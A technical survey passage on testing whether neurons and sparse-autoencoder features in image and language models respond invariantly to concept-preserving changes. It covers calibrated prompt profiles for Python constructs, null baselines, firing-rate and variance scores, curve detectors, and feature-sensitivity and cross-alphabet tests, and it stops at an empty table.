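Many researchers build their inputs from a template, a hand-written sentence with a few slots. Everything outside the slots stays fixed, which makes comparisons clean but ties the result to one wording. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show this in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, a study of circuits, the sets of connections inside a model that contribute most to a task. For subject-verb agreement, such as preferring a singular verb after "The book on the table", they computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, even though a person would see the same task in every prompt. A unit that belongs to only one group's circuits could therefore look invariant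 on some templates and fail on the rest.

A corpus sample, which consists of real passages that contain the concept, has more variety. But the researcher doesn't control what else varies with the concept, and has no matching passages without the concept to subtract.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes a declared distribution as a middle way. The researcher lists every property around the target, such as variable names, nesting, length and nearby statements, and measures how often each value occurs in a reference corpus. A program then generates prompts at those rates and logs every choice. Anyone can see what the population is, sample from it again, or use the log to work out what a different mixture would have given, without rerunning the model.

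### From prompts to a profile

Wilam tried this on OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, with 188 Python constructs: pieces of grammar such as the "for" loop, and built-in names such as "len". The rates came from 253,398 public Python files. Each construct has two sets of prompts of its own and shares a third with all the others:

- Set A contains the target in its role. For the "for" loop, these are loops with varying names, nesting and surrounding code.
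- Set B contains the same token outside that role, for instance "for" in a comment, a string or a list comprehension.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any target.

For each prompt, Wilam records all 147,456 neurons at the target's first token. Averaging over set A removes whatever is specific to single prompts. Subtracting the average over set B removes the response to the token itself, leaving the response to the role.

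Neurons differ in scale, so a raw difference can be large for one and negligible for another. Set C supplies the correction. It gives each neuron's ordinary mean μ₀ and ordinary spread σ₀, and an activation x becomes

z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀.

The neuron's entry in the profile is the mean of z over A minus the mean of z over B. Suppose a neuron has μ₀ = 3 and σ₀ = 0.5, and averages 4.5 on set A and 3.5 on set B. The standardised averages are (4.5 − 3)/0.5 = 3 and (3.5 − 3)/0.5 = 1, so the entry is 2. On average, the neuron's response to the loop is 2σ₀ higher than its response to the word alone. Another neuron with the same raw difference of 1 but σ₀ = 20 would get an entry of only 0.05.

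Wilam measures μ₀ and σ₀ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the token's class and which fifth of the prompt it is in. With coarser divisions, the top 5 percent of neurons, which Wilam calls the construct's carriers, overlap with the original carriers by a median of only 0.73 to 0.87.

Each entry in a profile is an average, so it can hide a neuron that responds to only some examples of a construct. A neuron that responds by two spreads to every loop gets an entry of 2, and so does one that responds by four spreads to half the loops and not at all to the rest, though only the first is invariant. Each construct's prompts come from eight structural shapes, called cores, and the recordings keep a separate average for each core. A researcher could use these separate averages to tell many such neurons apart.

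### The noise unit and the nine checks

To learn how much of a profile is noise, Wilam draws the whole battery of prompts twice. If cos is the cosine similarity between the two resulting profiles, their distance is

d = √(2(1 − cos)).

For the "for" loop at the end of training, the cosine is 0.984, which gives d = √0.032 ≈ 0.18. Wilam uses this distance as the noise unit and states differences between profiles as multiples of it. The two batteries share the eight cores and differ only in names and surroundings, so they are not fully independent, and the unit leaves out noise from the choice of cores. For confidence intervals, Wilam resamples the cores instead.

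Nine checks then establish whether and how the battery can be used on this model. Two of them are gates, and readers should disregard the profile if either fails. The other seven limit what readers can conclude from it.

| Check | Question | Result on OpenCoder-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled labels (gate) | Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | Passed: the real profile is a median 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
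| Split halves (gate) | Do two halves of the same set produce a "profile"? | Passed: 12.8 times |
| Repeated draw | Do the two batteries agree? | Median cosine 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts does a stable profile need? | Median 56 of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | Median 2.4% of neurons affected, but over 5% for eight statements |
| Re-weighting | Does a different mixture of surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median 2.34 noise units |
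| Calibration | Are the intervals wide enough? | Too narrow for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Do A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | No, for all eight constructs tested |
| Floor on σ₀ | Does the minimum allowed spread matter? | Hardly: at most 0.035 noise units |

Both gates, and the checks of convergence and length, ran on only 31 constructs, because they need the activations from every single prompt.

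The re-weighting result matters most for a claim of invariance, because changing how often various names, lengths and neighbours occur does not change the concept but moved the profile by more than one noise unit for 184 of the 188 constructs. The profiles remain similar, with a median cosine of about 0.91, so the response to a construct is broadly stable but depends partly on its surroundings. Without a declared mixture of inputs, two researchers could get different profiles of the same construct and be unable to find out why.

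The companion check showed that statements such as "if" and "while" had different neighbours in the A and B prompts, so their profiles partly reflect those neighbours. Correcting the mismatch moved the "for" profile by 2.95 noise units and left its list of carrier neurons essentially unchanged. The "with" profile moved by 5.50 noise units, and some of the neurons on its list changed.

### What the Python profiles show

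The clearest test of invariance arose by accident, because the tokeniser treats an indented "for" and a "for" at the start of a line as different tokens, though both begin the same kind of loop. Their carriers overlap by 0.49, compared with 0.05 by chance and about 0.84 between two batteries for the same token. The neurons therefore don't simply follow the role, nor do they simply follow the token, since the "for" of a loop and the "for" of a comprehension share only about a quarter of their carriers. Testing indented loops alone would not have shown that the carriers differ between the two loop tokens.

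The carriers affect the model's predictions. For 16 constructs, the grammar largely fixes a later token, as with the colon after "for x in y". Setting the carriers to zero raised the prediction loss on that token by a median of 0.40 nats more than setting an equally large random group to zero, which made the correct token about a third less likely than it was with the random group set to zero. This result applies to groups of 7,373 neurons and does not show that any single neuron matters.

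These results come from Wilam's tests of one model on one programming language at one point in training. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed the same constructs through two trillion tokens of training. The plan, fixed in advance, assumed that the carriers of most constructs would settle at some point, but they did not settle for any of the 169 constructs that could be followed. Of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens, 14 percent were still carriers at the end, although the model's loss at the grammar-fixed positions had stopped improving long before.

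A negative result like this is informative only to the extent that the test could have detected the alternative. To check this, Wilam inserted artificial settling into the measured series. The test found 99 percent of the abrupt cases, but none of the gradual ones placed at 1 trillion tokens or later. The data therefore rule out an abrupt settling between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but a slow one near the end remains possible.

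### Choosing a null baseline

Chance is often too low a baseline. Two random sets of 5 percent of the neurons overlap by 0.05, but when Wilam ran both batteries through OpenCoder with untrained, random weights, the carriers from the two batteries overlapped by 0.28. The architecture and the prompts produce that much agreement without any training. The trained model's 0.84 is well above both baselines. A result of 0.25 would have been well above chance but below the untrained model's overlap, so it would not have been evidence that the model had learned anything.

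*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper describes a similar case in BERT. Simple classifiers, trained on each layer's activations to tell positive from negative film reviews, beat guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Random networks can also do well on label-based tests, so this baseline is worth running for both label-based and invariance-based tests.

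The comparison gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the null is true. With B draws from the null,

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

With twenty random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is low enough to test one unit chosen in advance at the 0.05 level, but not to search through many units. If 1,000 units are tested and none of them track the concept, about 50 will still pass at that level by chance. Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides 0.05 by 1,000, and reaching that threshold takes at least 19,999 draws. Choosing a few units beforehand requires far fewer draws.

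Different nulls answer different questions, and the choice depends on the claim.

| Null baseline | What it keeps | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled A and B labels | The trained model and the prompts | The difference is sampling noise |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the prompts | Training contributed nothing the test can detect |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model knows about single tokens | The result was already present in the tokens |
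| Random directions in place of learned features | The trained model | The learned features are no better than arbitrary ones |
| Random units, matched in number and layer | The model and the size of the intervention | Any similar group would do as well |

Bolukbasi and colleagues' results show that the conclusion can change with the baseline. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences of 80 percent of the neurons, compared with 14 percent of randomly drawn groups of sentences and 82 percent of random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. The patterns are real, but they are no reason to prefer neurons to random directions as units.

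SAE features have done little better against a comparable control. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, held parts of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the parts that are not held fixed still learn, so the control casts doubt on the learned directions rather than on everything an SAE does.

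Sometimes an effect survives such a control but its proposed explanation loses support. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers changes a model's activations by about 16 standard deviations more than repeated training runs differ from one another. Replacing the trained SAE with random directions gave almost the same figure. The result therefore shows that fine-tuning changes the activations, but it isn't evidence about SAE features.

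In experiments that alter units, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares the group under test with random groups that have the same number of features in the same layers. Without that match, a larger effect might only reflect a larger intervention.

### Who decides what preserves the concept?

A critic can object that the procedure is circular, because whoever chooses the concept-preserving changes must already know what the concept is and so supplies it by hand, just as someone writing labels does.

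The formal theory in Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, makes this dependence explicit. It starts from a person h and a concept map, which gives the degree to which a word such as "round" applies to an object z according to h. The model has concept maps of its own. The first symmetry requires that any change which raises the person's score also raise the model's. Write c(z) for the model's scores on all the shared concepts. The changes that preserve them are

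G_c(z) = { g : c(g·z) = c(z) },

and the second symmetry requires that the model's output be invariant under all of them.

Turning an apple upside down makes it neither more nor less round, so a model's output must not change if it depends only on shared concepts such as roundness. This condition applies to the whole model's output, but testing one unit requires the same set of changes. To decide whether a change belongs to G_c(z), someone has to evaluate c, and the first symmetry ties c to the person's judgement. Barbiero and colleagues accept this dependence because they define interpretability relative to a particular user. Where they have no explicit transformation, they use pairs of objects that the person has ranked, which reintroduces labels.

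The critic is right that the test depends on human judgement, but that judgement is written down as a rule, which has practical advantages over a list of labels. A rule takes less work to apply. Wilam's generator and a Python parser produced 569,270 prompts without anyone annotating them one by one. A rule is also public, so a reader who thinks that a comprehension is a kind of loop can find the line that puts it in set B, change it and repeat the test. Readers can't do this with an annotator's thousands of small decisions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view of research choices in general. Nothing prevents researchers from choosing a task that favours their explanation, so they must report the choice and let readers treat it as an assumption.

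Choosing the changes also doesn't determine the result. Python's grammar treats an indented loop and a loop at the start of a line as the same construct, so invariance would mean that the model uses the same carriers for both. The carriers overlapped by only about half.

A rule also specifies less than a label does. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) treats a set of harmless changes as dividing all inputs into classes of equivalent inputs. Any property that stays constant within every class is invariant. If the changes are small rotations and shifts in brightness, "contains a dog" and "contains grass" are both invariant. The researcher has therefore not put "dog" in by hand, which weakens the objection. For the same reason, passing the invariance test cannot show whether the dog or the grass drives the unit, and the tools for editing one of them out introduce their own errors.

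The claim that this takes little effort also needs qualifying. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) observes that it is easy to name a set of transformations but hard to find the right distribution over them. Wilam's re-weighting check supports this, since the profile changed even though every prompt in the new mixture still followed the rule.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit in the model. People would then not have to judge which inputs belong to a task, but invariance would be true by definition, because any input that engaged a different circuit would belong to a different task.

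The objection applies fully when no independent rule exists. For a new setting, Wilam requires a list of concepts fixed outside the model, a parser or tagger that decides when each is present, and a definition of what counts as the same token outside its role. Python's grammar provides most of this, but deception has no equivalent. Suppose a seller knows that a car's brakes failed last year's inspection. "The brakes were inspected last year" is true but misleading, and "the brakes passed inspection last year" is false. If misleading truths count as deception, replacing one sentence with the other preserves the concept, and a unit that responds only to the false sentence is too narrow. If deception requires a falsehood, the same unit is behaving correctly, and we can't tell from the activations which definition is right.

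In borderline cases, even simple changes can make it unclear what invariance requires. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (2022) gives the example of a blurred picture that is equally likely to show a car or a tree. It is unclear whether the chance of a car should still be one half after a rotation. A researcher can use a narrower concept that a program can check, such as a statement that contradicts a fact given earlier in the prompt. This makes the rule public again, but passing the test shows only that the unit responds to contradiction. Calling it a deception unit would need a separate argument.

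## Measuring invariance in image models

Invariance is easiest to test on images because a program can rotate, shift or rescale a picture by an exact amount. The difficulty is designing a measure on which a unit that always gives the same response cannot score well. The measure that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2009 is still the simplest, and most of the changes in later measures address its weaknesses.

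### The firing-rate score

The procedure for one unit has five steps.

1. Record the unit's activation on many random inputs, and set a threshold that it exceeds on 1 percent of them. Above the threshold, the unit "fires". The share of random inputs on which it fires is the global firing rate, G = 0.01.
2. Find the inputs that activate the unit most.
3. Transform each of them by every amount in a fixed set, such as all rotations of less than 15 degrees.
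4. Count the share of these transformed inputs on which the unit fires. This is the local firing rate, L.
5. Compute S = L / G.

Suppose step 2 yields 50 inputs and step 3 makes 20 versions of each. If the unit fires on 300 of the 1,000 transformed inputs, L is 0.30 and S is 0.30 / 0.01 = 30. If it fires on all of them, S is 100, the highest possible score at this threshold. A unit with constant output has no threshold at which it fires on 1 percent of random inputs, so it fires on everything, and S is 1 / 1 = 1. A unit that fires as often on transformed inputs as on random ones also scores 1, so 1 is the natural null baseline.

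The 1 percent rule works better for rare concepts than for common ones. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and 5 percent of the random pictures contain one. Only a fifth of the dog pictures, those with the highest activations, then exceed the threshold. A rotation that slightly lowers the response can push a dog picture below the threshold, even if the unit still separates dogs from everything else.

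### Gratings and videos

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the procedure on two kinds of input. The first was gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark stripes, in 4 stripe widths, 21 orientations and 21 phases (sideways shifts of the stripes), or 1,764 combinations. One percent of these is about 18 gratings, fewer than the 21 phases of a single width and orientation. A unit can therefore score well for invariance to phase, but can hardly do so for phase and orientation together. If it responded equally to all 441 gratings of one width, G would be 0.25 and S could not exceed 4.

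The second kind of input was natural video at sixty frames per second. The "transformed" versions of an image patch were the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later. Separate videos showed translation, rotation within the picture plane, and rotation that reveals a new side of an object. A camera can film this last change, which no formula can produce from a photograph. Across 378 small networks, the translation videos gave similar results to shifting the phase of a grating. The results matched less closely for rotation within the plane, probably because the team turned the camera by hand, which introduced other movements.

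On the video test, single-layer networks without regularisation (penalties on large weights and frequent activation) scored 25.88 on average over their units, and the best single-layer network scored 32.41. This means the average unit fired on roughly 26 percent of the neighbouring frames in the unregularised networks and 32 percent in the best one. These older networks took patches of 14 by 14 pixels as input and were trained one layer at a time, so their scores don't indicate what a modern model should score.

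The score also depends heavily on the inputs. In the second layer of another network from the same study, the translation score was 95.3 with gratings and 23.0 with videos. That network is designed to have some invariance to small shifts, so measuring how much of either score came from training would require a comparison with random weights.

### What later measures changed

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020), in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?*, object that the top 1 percent of images may leave out activity that the network needs. They instead scale each neuron's activations to a maximum of 1 and choose the highest threshold at which silencing every neuron whose activation is below it lowers the network's accuracy by only about 1 percent. This threshold was 0.1 for a network trained on faces and 0.05 for one trained on ImageNet, a large collection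 of labelled photographs. With these thresholds, a typical neuron counted as active on 1 to 20 percent of images.

They also replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. If f(x) is the activation on an image and f(Tx) the activation on its transformed version, the invariance for that image is

h(x) = 1 − |f(Tx) − f(x)| / (f(Tx) + f(x)).

A drop from 0.8 to 0.4 gives 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. The neuron's coefficient is the average of h over all images on which it is active before or after the change. This includes images that activate it only after the change, which the 2009 procedure would miss because it starts from the strongest inputs.

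Zaidi and colleagues used the coefficient to show why accuracy is a poor substitute for testing units. They trained networks on pictures in which only some categories appeared transformed, for example blurred. When there were very few such categories, the network classified their transformed pictures almost perfectly, but its neurons had almost no invariance and it did badly on transformed pictures of the other categories. It had apparently learned to treat blur as a sign of those few categories. As more categories appeared transformed in training, invariance rose together with accuracy on the remaining categories. The rise was much larger for blurring than for rotation.

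Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) raise more practical objections in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*. (Facundo Quiroga is a different researcher from the Quian Quiroga of the Halle Berry recordings.) Finding an exact 1 percent threshold requires storing and sorting every activation of every unit, and the choice of 1 percent is arbitrary. To score a whole network, Goodfellow and colleagues sometimes averaged only the best 20 percent of units, reasoning that different units may be invariant to different things, but they gave no rule for choosing that share.

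The alternative needs no threshold. Put the activations in a table with one row per picture and one column per transformation. The transformation variance TV is the variance within a row, averaged over rows, and the sample variance SV is the variance within a column, averaged over columns. The normalised variance is

NV = TV / SV.

A model might be shown a dog and a teapot, each at three rotations. A unit with activations 8, 9 and 10 for the dog and 0, 1 and 2 for the teapot has TV = 1 and SV = 32, so NV is about 0.03. Switching objects changes its activation far more than rotating them does. A unit with activation 9 for the upright dog and 0 for the other five images has TV = SV = 13.5, so NV is 1, and rotation affects it as much as switching objects does.

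The three scores treat a constant unit differently:

| Score | Inputs used | Perfect invariance | Constant, non-zero unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, Goodfellow and colleagues | The strongest inputs and their transformed versions | 100 | 1 |
| Average h, Zaidi and colleagues | Images that activate the unit before or after the change | 1 | 1, a perfect score |
| NV, Quiroga and colleagues | All images | 0 | 0/0, set to 1 by convention |

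Anyone who reports the average h for a single unit therefore also needs to report how many images activate it.

To check whether the scores detect invariance at all, Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on progressively stronger transformations. Normalised variance showed the expected increase in invariance, mostly in the last layers, but the 2009 score did not, and often showed a decrease. The way they computed the 2009 score weakens this evidence against it. To save memory, they estimated the thresholds from a normal distribution, which fits few units well. Their written formula also computes the local rate over the whole dataset rather than over the unit's strongest inputs. If their code does the same, L and G measure nearly the same thing, and their ratio stays close to 1 whatever the unit does.

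### When the response should change

Invariance is the wrong requirement when the transformation changes part of the concept. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each respond to curves in a particular orientation. If such a neuron fires on curves within 45 degrees of its preferred orientation, it fires for a quarter of a full circle of rotations, so S is 25. Over rotations of up to 15 degrees, S is 100, and neither figure describes the neuron well.

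A better description is a tuning curve, which plots activation against the angle of the stimulus. If the neurons detect rotated versions of one feature, neuron j should respond to a curve at angle θ with roughly h(θ − θ_j), where θ_j is its preferred angle and h is a single bump shared by the whole group. Rotating the picture should then lower one neuron's response and raise its neighbour's by a predictable amount, which is called equivariance. As predicted, each of the ten neurons had one bump, and as one stopped firing, another started.

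Many of the natural pictures that most strongly activated one neuron, 3b:379, showed clocks, so even rotating these pictures could not establish whether it responded to curves or to clocks. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew curves and varied their angle, radius, colour and brightness. Plain drawn curves raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and curves with a wide range of radii activated the neurons. Drawn angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners became rounder. These results make it very unlikely that 3b:379 is a clock detector.

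They don't show that nothing else activates the neuron. One team member labelled more than 800 pictures by hand, and those labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of 3b:379's expected activation. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and noise, and found faint curves in many of the pictures labelled as having none. Using the drawn curves, the team also found that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which a test at a handful of angles could easily miss.

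The tuning curves of a group of neurons can also reveal missing detectors. The ten neurons leave gaps at some angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which uses the same drawn curves and circular plots, finds SAE features that fill them. *Curve Circuits* (2021) compares the natural neurons with a hand-built curve-detecting network as a kind of positive control. The two respond similarly across a range of radii and angles.

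### Vision transformers and SAE features

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes each one much as a language model processes a token. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) repeats the curve test on SAE features from such a model. In the second layer, each curve feature is active at a specific angle, and together the features cover all angles. The paper also describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that fires when the corner lines up with the patch grid but not when it straddles two patches. Its strongest examples would all be corners, so the label "corner" would look right, but shifting the corner by a few pixels shows that the feature detects corners only in certain positions.

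Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, bring back gratings on a larger scale, with 36 orientations, 4 phases and 5 stripe widths. They measure how strongly a unit prefers one orientation by

OSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ),

where r(θ) is the tuning curve with its lowest value subtracted. Each orientation contributes an arrow of length r(θ), pointing in the direction 2θ because a grating turned by 180 degrees looks the same. Equal responses at all orientations cancel out to 0, and a response at only one gives 1. Horizontal and vertical arrows point in opposite directions, so a unit that responds equally to horizontal and vertical stripes and to nothing in between also scores 0. Only the full tuning curve distinguishes it from a unit with no preference.

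For each unit, they keep the stripe width with the highest OSI, which inflates the result. They account for this in the null baseline by shuffling the orientation labels at every width and again keeping the highest value. A unit counts as selective at p < 0.05, so about 5 percent of units would pass by chance. They also combine responses across phases by a root mean square before drawing the tuning curve. This makes the curve insensitive to phase by construction, so it can't be evidence that the unit itself is insensitive to phase.

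In most of the models, orientation affects the activations most strongly in the early or middle layers, and its effect fades towards the end. Mohan and colleagues followed one model through training and found that its early-to-middle layers gained orientation-selective neurons compared with an untrained copy, while its deep layers lost them. Invariance to orientation would produce such a loss in the deep layers, but tests with gratings alone cannot show that those layers respond to objects at every angle.

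An ordinary SAE can also make an invariant concept look like several narrow ones. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that if rotating a picture changes the model's activations, an SAE may need a separate feature for the same object in each orientation. Each feature then fails the rotation test. To see whether the changes are at least predictable, they learned one matrix M such that

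activations(rotated picture) ≈ M × activations(original picture).

When pictures of simple shapes were rotated by 90 degrees, M explained more than 97 percent of the variance in the rotated activations in a vision transformer and two other kinds of network. A researcher who finds four narrow features should therefore check whether they are rotated copies of one another before concluding that the model lacks the general concept. Real photographs may be less orderly than these shapes.

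Movement can split a concept in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025) measures how much the active features overlap from one frame to the next as a handwritten digit drifts across the image. In an ordinary SAE, the active features change quickly, while a design that handles position separately keeps the overlap near 1.

Several recent studies test a model's whole representation rather than single units. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), the similarity between the representations of a picture and its rotated copy falls as the angle grows, for every image model tested. It falls most steeply for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without human labels. *What DINO saw* (2026) rotates a picture by 90 degrees, turns the features back, and uses them to mark the objects in it. The overlap between the marked and correct regions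 drops from 0.762 to 0.456, whereas shifting the picture hardly changes it. The readout that marks the objects was not trained on rotated features, so the information may still be there in a changed form, as the matrix M would allow. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026), transformers trained on more rotated copies of 3D shapes have more invariant attention patterns, relative to a random baseline.

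### Searching for the changes a unit ignores

All these tests start from a list of transformations chosen in advance. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, instead search for changes that leave a unit's activation unchanged. An image generator produces candidate pictures, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps those that differ most from a reference picture while changing the unit's activation least. The difference between pictures can be measured in pixels or in the activations of an earlier layer.

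The test covered 77 output units of an image classifier, each standing for one category. The pictures found by maximising the pixel difference differed more from the reference than two ImageNet photographs typically differ from each other, yet the activation fell by only 34 percent on average. Strong rotations, shifts and rescalings changed fewer pixels but reduced the activation more, so testing only a fixed list of such transformations can make a unit look less invariant than it is. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast. Maximising it in middle layers mostly altered texture and colour, and maximising it in deep layers mostly altered the object's pose.

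The search also tests selectivity, because a person can check whether the pictures it returns still show the concept. If a "cup" unit stays active on a picture in which nobody can see a cup, the unit is invariant to changes that remove the concept. People had more trouble recognising the pictures for an ordinarily trained classifier than for one trained to resist adversarial changes (small alterations designed to cause errors). This check reintroduces human judgement, but only for the pictures that the search returns.

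### Where image tests mislead

Almost any unit looks invariant under small transformations. Five video frames last a twelfth of a second, for example, and many objects barely move in that time. Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018), in *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, increased the size of each change step by step and found that a classifier's output was stable up to a point that depended on both the transformation and the object. The choice of object matters because some objects, such as an orange, look much the same at every angle, so rotating them doesn't test invariance. It is safer to include objects that the change visibly alters, and to plot the response against the size of the change rather than report one score.

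Large transformations cause the opposite problem, because they can produce pictures unlike anything in training. Shrinking or shifting a picture leaves an empty border, and rotating it leaves empty corners. Quiroga and colleagues note that units near the edge may have received only black pixels in training and then respond when a shifted object reaches them. When they shrank pictures, they filled the border with reflections to limit this effect. A researcher can also add the same empty corners to the unrotated picture. If the response drops there too, the corners rather than the rotation cause the drop.

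The most serious failure is that a unit that detects grass can get a perfect score on a test for dogs. Rotating, shifting or rescaling a photograph of a dog on a lawn transforms the grass along with the dog, so the grass unit keeps firing and S is 100. Replacing S with NV does not fix this. The drawn curves worked because they contained a curve and no clock. The equivalent for dogs is to change the background while keeping the animal.

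## Measuring invariance in language models

Text has no equivalent of rotation, because no formula rewords a sentence by a fixed amount without changing its meaning. Researchers testing units in language models therefore need other ways to vary a text while preserving the concept. They can have a language model write new texts that resemble a unit's activating examples, or they can change a sentence's wording, language or alphabet. Most of the SAE features tested so far respond reliably to texts much like those that already activate them, but less reliably when the same content appears in a form that was probably rarer in the model's training data.

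### Generating texts like the activating examples

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. Measuring this doesn't require anyone to name the concept, unlike the sensitivity in Pohl and colleagues' formulas. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of ordinary text and collect 15 activating examples for the feature: the ten strongest, and five drawn at random with a preference for strong activations. Cut each one down to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
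2. Show these examples to a language model, with the activating tokens marked, and request ten new texts that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the ways the examples vary.
3. Run the new texts through the original model and its SAE.
4. Divide the number of new texts that activate the feature by ten.

For a feature that activates on the word "watermelon", the new texts include a list of sorbet ingredients and a birthday eating competition. The procedure never uses a description of the feature. When Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the request, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. If the procedure used a description, a low score could mean either that the description was poor or that the feature was unreliable.

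Shortening the examples can remove words that a feature depends on, so Tian and colleagues kept only features that stayed active on at least 90 percent of their own shortened examples. They also dropped features with fewer than 15 examples. In a collection of smaller SAEs, the 90 percent rule excluded about 35 percent of the features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. In a collection of larger SAEs, the share excluded rose from 51 percent for SAEs with 65,000 features to 79 percent for SAEs with a million. The published scores therefore describe fairly common features that need little context. The 90 percent rule would almost certainly have excluded a feature for statements that contradict something several paragraphs earlier.

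A feature could also score badly because the generated texts are poor. To test this, raters, including at least one member of the team, compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. Of these texts, 62 were generated texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were real activating examples and 16 came from other features. The raters judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, against 83 percent of the real ones, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. With samples this small, a modest difference in quality could go unnoticed, but bad generation doesn't explain most of the failures. A feature may still follow some regularity that people don't see in the examples. It could then be perfectly reliable, and the mistake would be to say that it tracks the concept people see in them.

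Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filter, and most of those had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with very good descriptions (a label-based score of at least 0.9), 82, or about 6 percent, had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they stayed inactive on at least half of the texts that should activate them. Of these, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24.

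Ten texts per feature are enough to estimate average sensitivity across many features, but too few to judge a single feature. If the texts were independent, a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15 percent of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 0.9 would do so about 0.2 percent of the time. Some failures may also be caused by the generated texts. Eight well-described features had a sensitivity of exactly 0, and Tian and colleagues suspect that three of them failed because the new texts began with the activating phrase, leaving no context before it. Generating more texts and reading the ones that fail would make the judgment of a single feature more reliable.

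Sensitivity falls as SAEs grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline appeared across seven SAE designs and remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features activate. SAEs that allow more features to be active at once scored somewhat higher. The comparison covers a smaller share of the features in wider SAEs because the filter removes more of them, and nobody knows how the excluded features would have scored on longer texts.

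High sensitivity is not evidence of selectivity. A feature that is active on all text has a sensitivity of 1, for the same reason that a constant unit is perfectly invariant. A polysemantic feature can also score high, because a generator that sees examples about tigers and cars can write about both. The generator also models the form of the new texts on the examples. If all 15 examples are in English, the new texts will probably be in English too, and the feature can score 1 without being tested on the concept in another language.

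### Changing the form of a sentence

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) starts from sentences instead of from a feature's examples. The test uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian from a collection of professional translations. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss, so the two Serbian versions have the same words in the same order. A language model also paraphrased the sentences, and native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected them where necessary. They accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91 percent of the Russian ones and 71 percent of the Serbian ones.

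A language with two native alphabets, such as Serbian, allows a cleaner test than a language rewritten in an alphabet it doesn't normally use. According to Karne, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found that writing a non-Latin-script language in Latin letters activates largely different features. But such text is rare in training data, so rewriting it changes both the alphabet and how familiar the text is to the model. Serbian reduces the difference in familiarity but doesn't remove it, since Cyrillic Serbian is probably rarer online than Latin Serbian.

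Karne ran all versions through Gemma 3 27B, a language model with 62 layers, and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each sentence. The test includes a feature-sentence pair only if the feature is active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. These texts differ in alphabet, language and wording, so a feature that responds to both probably responds to something in the meaning. Neither text is Serbian, so the selection doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet.

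Karne then discards features whose automatic label describes the form of the text, such as "Cyrillic characters". This step uses labels, but the result doesn't depend on it: without it, the ratio between the miss rates for the two alphabets hardly changes. At layer 53, the selection leaves 1,392 pairs from 555 features. For each version c of the sentences, the miss rate is

MR(c) = (pairs whose feature is inactive on version c) / (all pairs).

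| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
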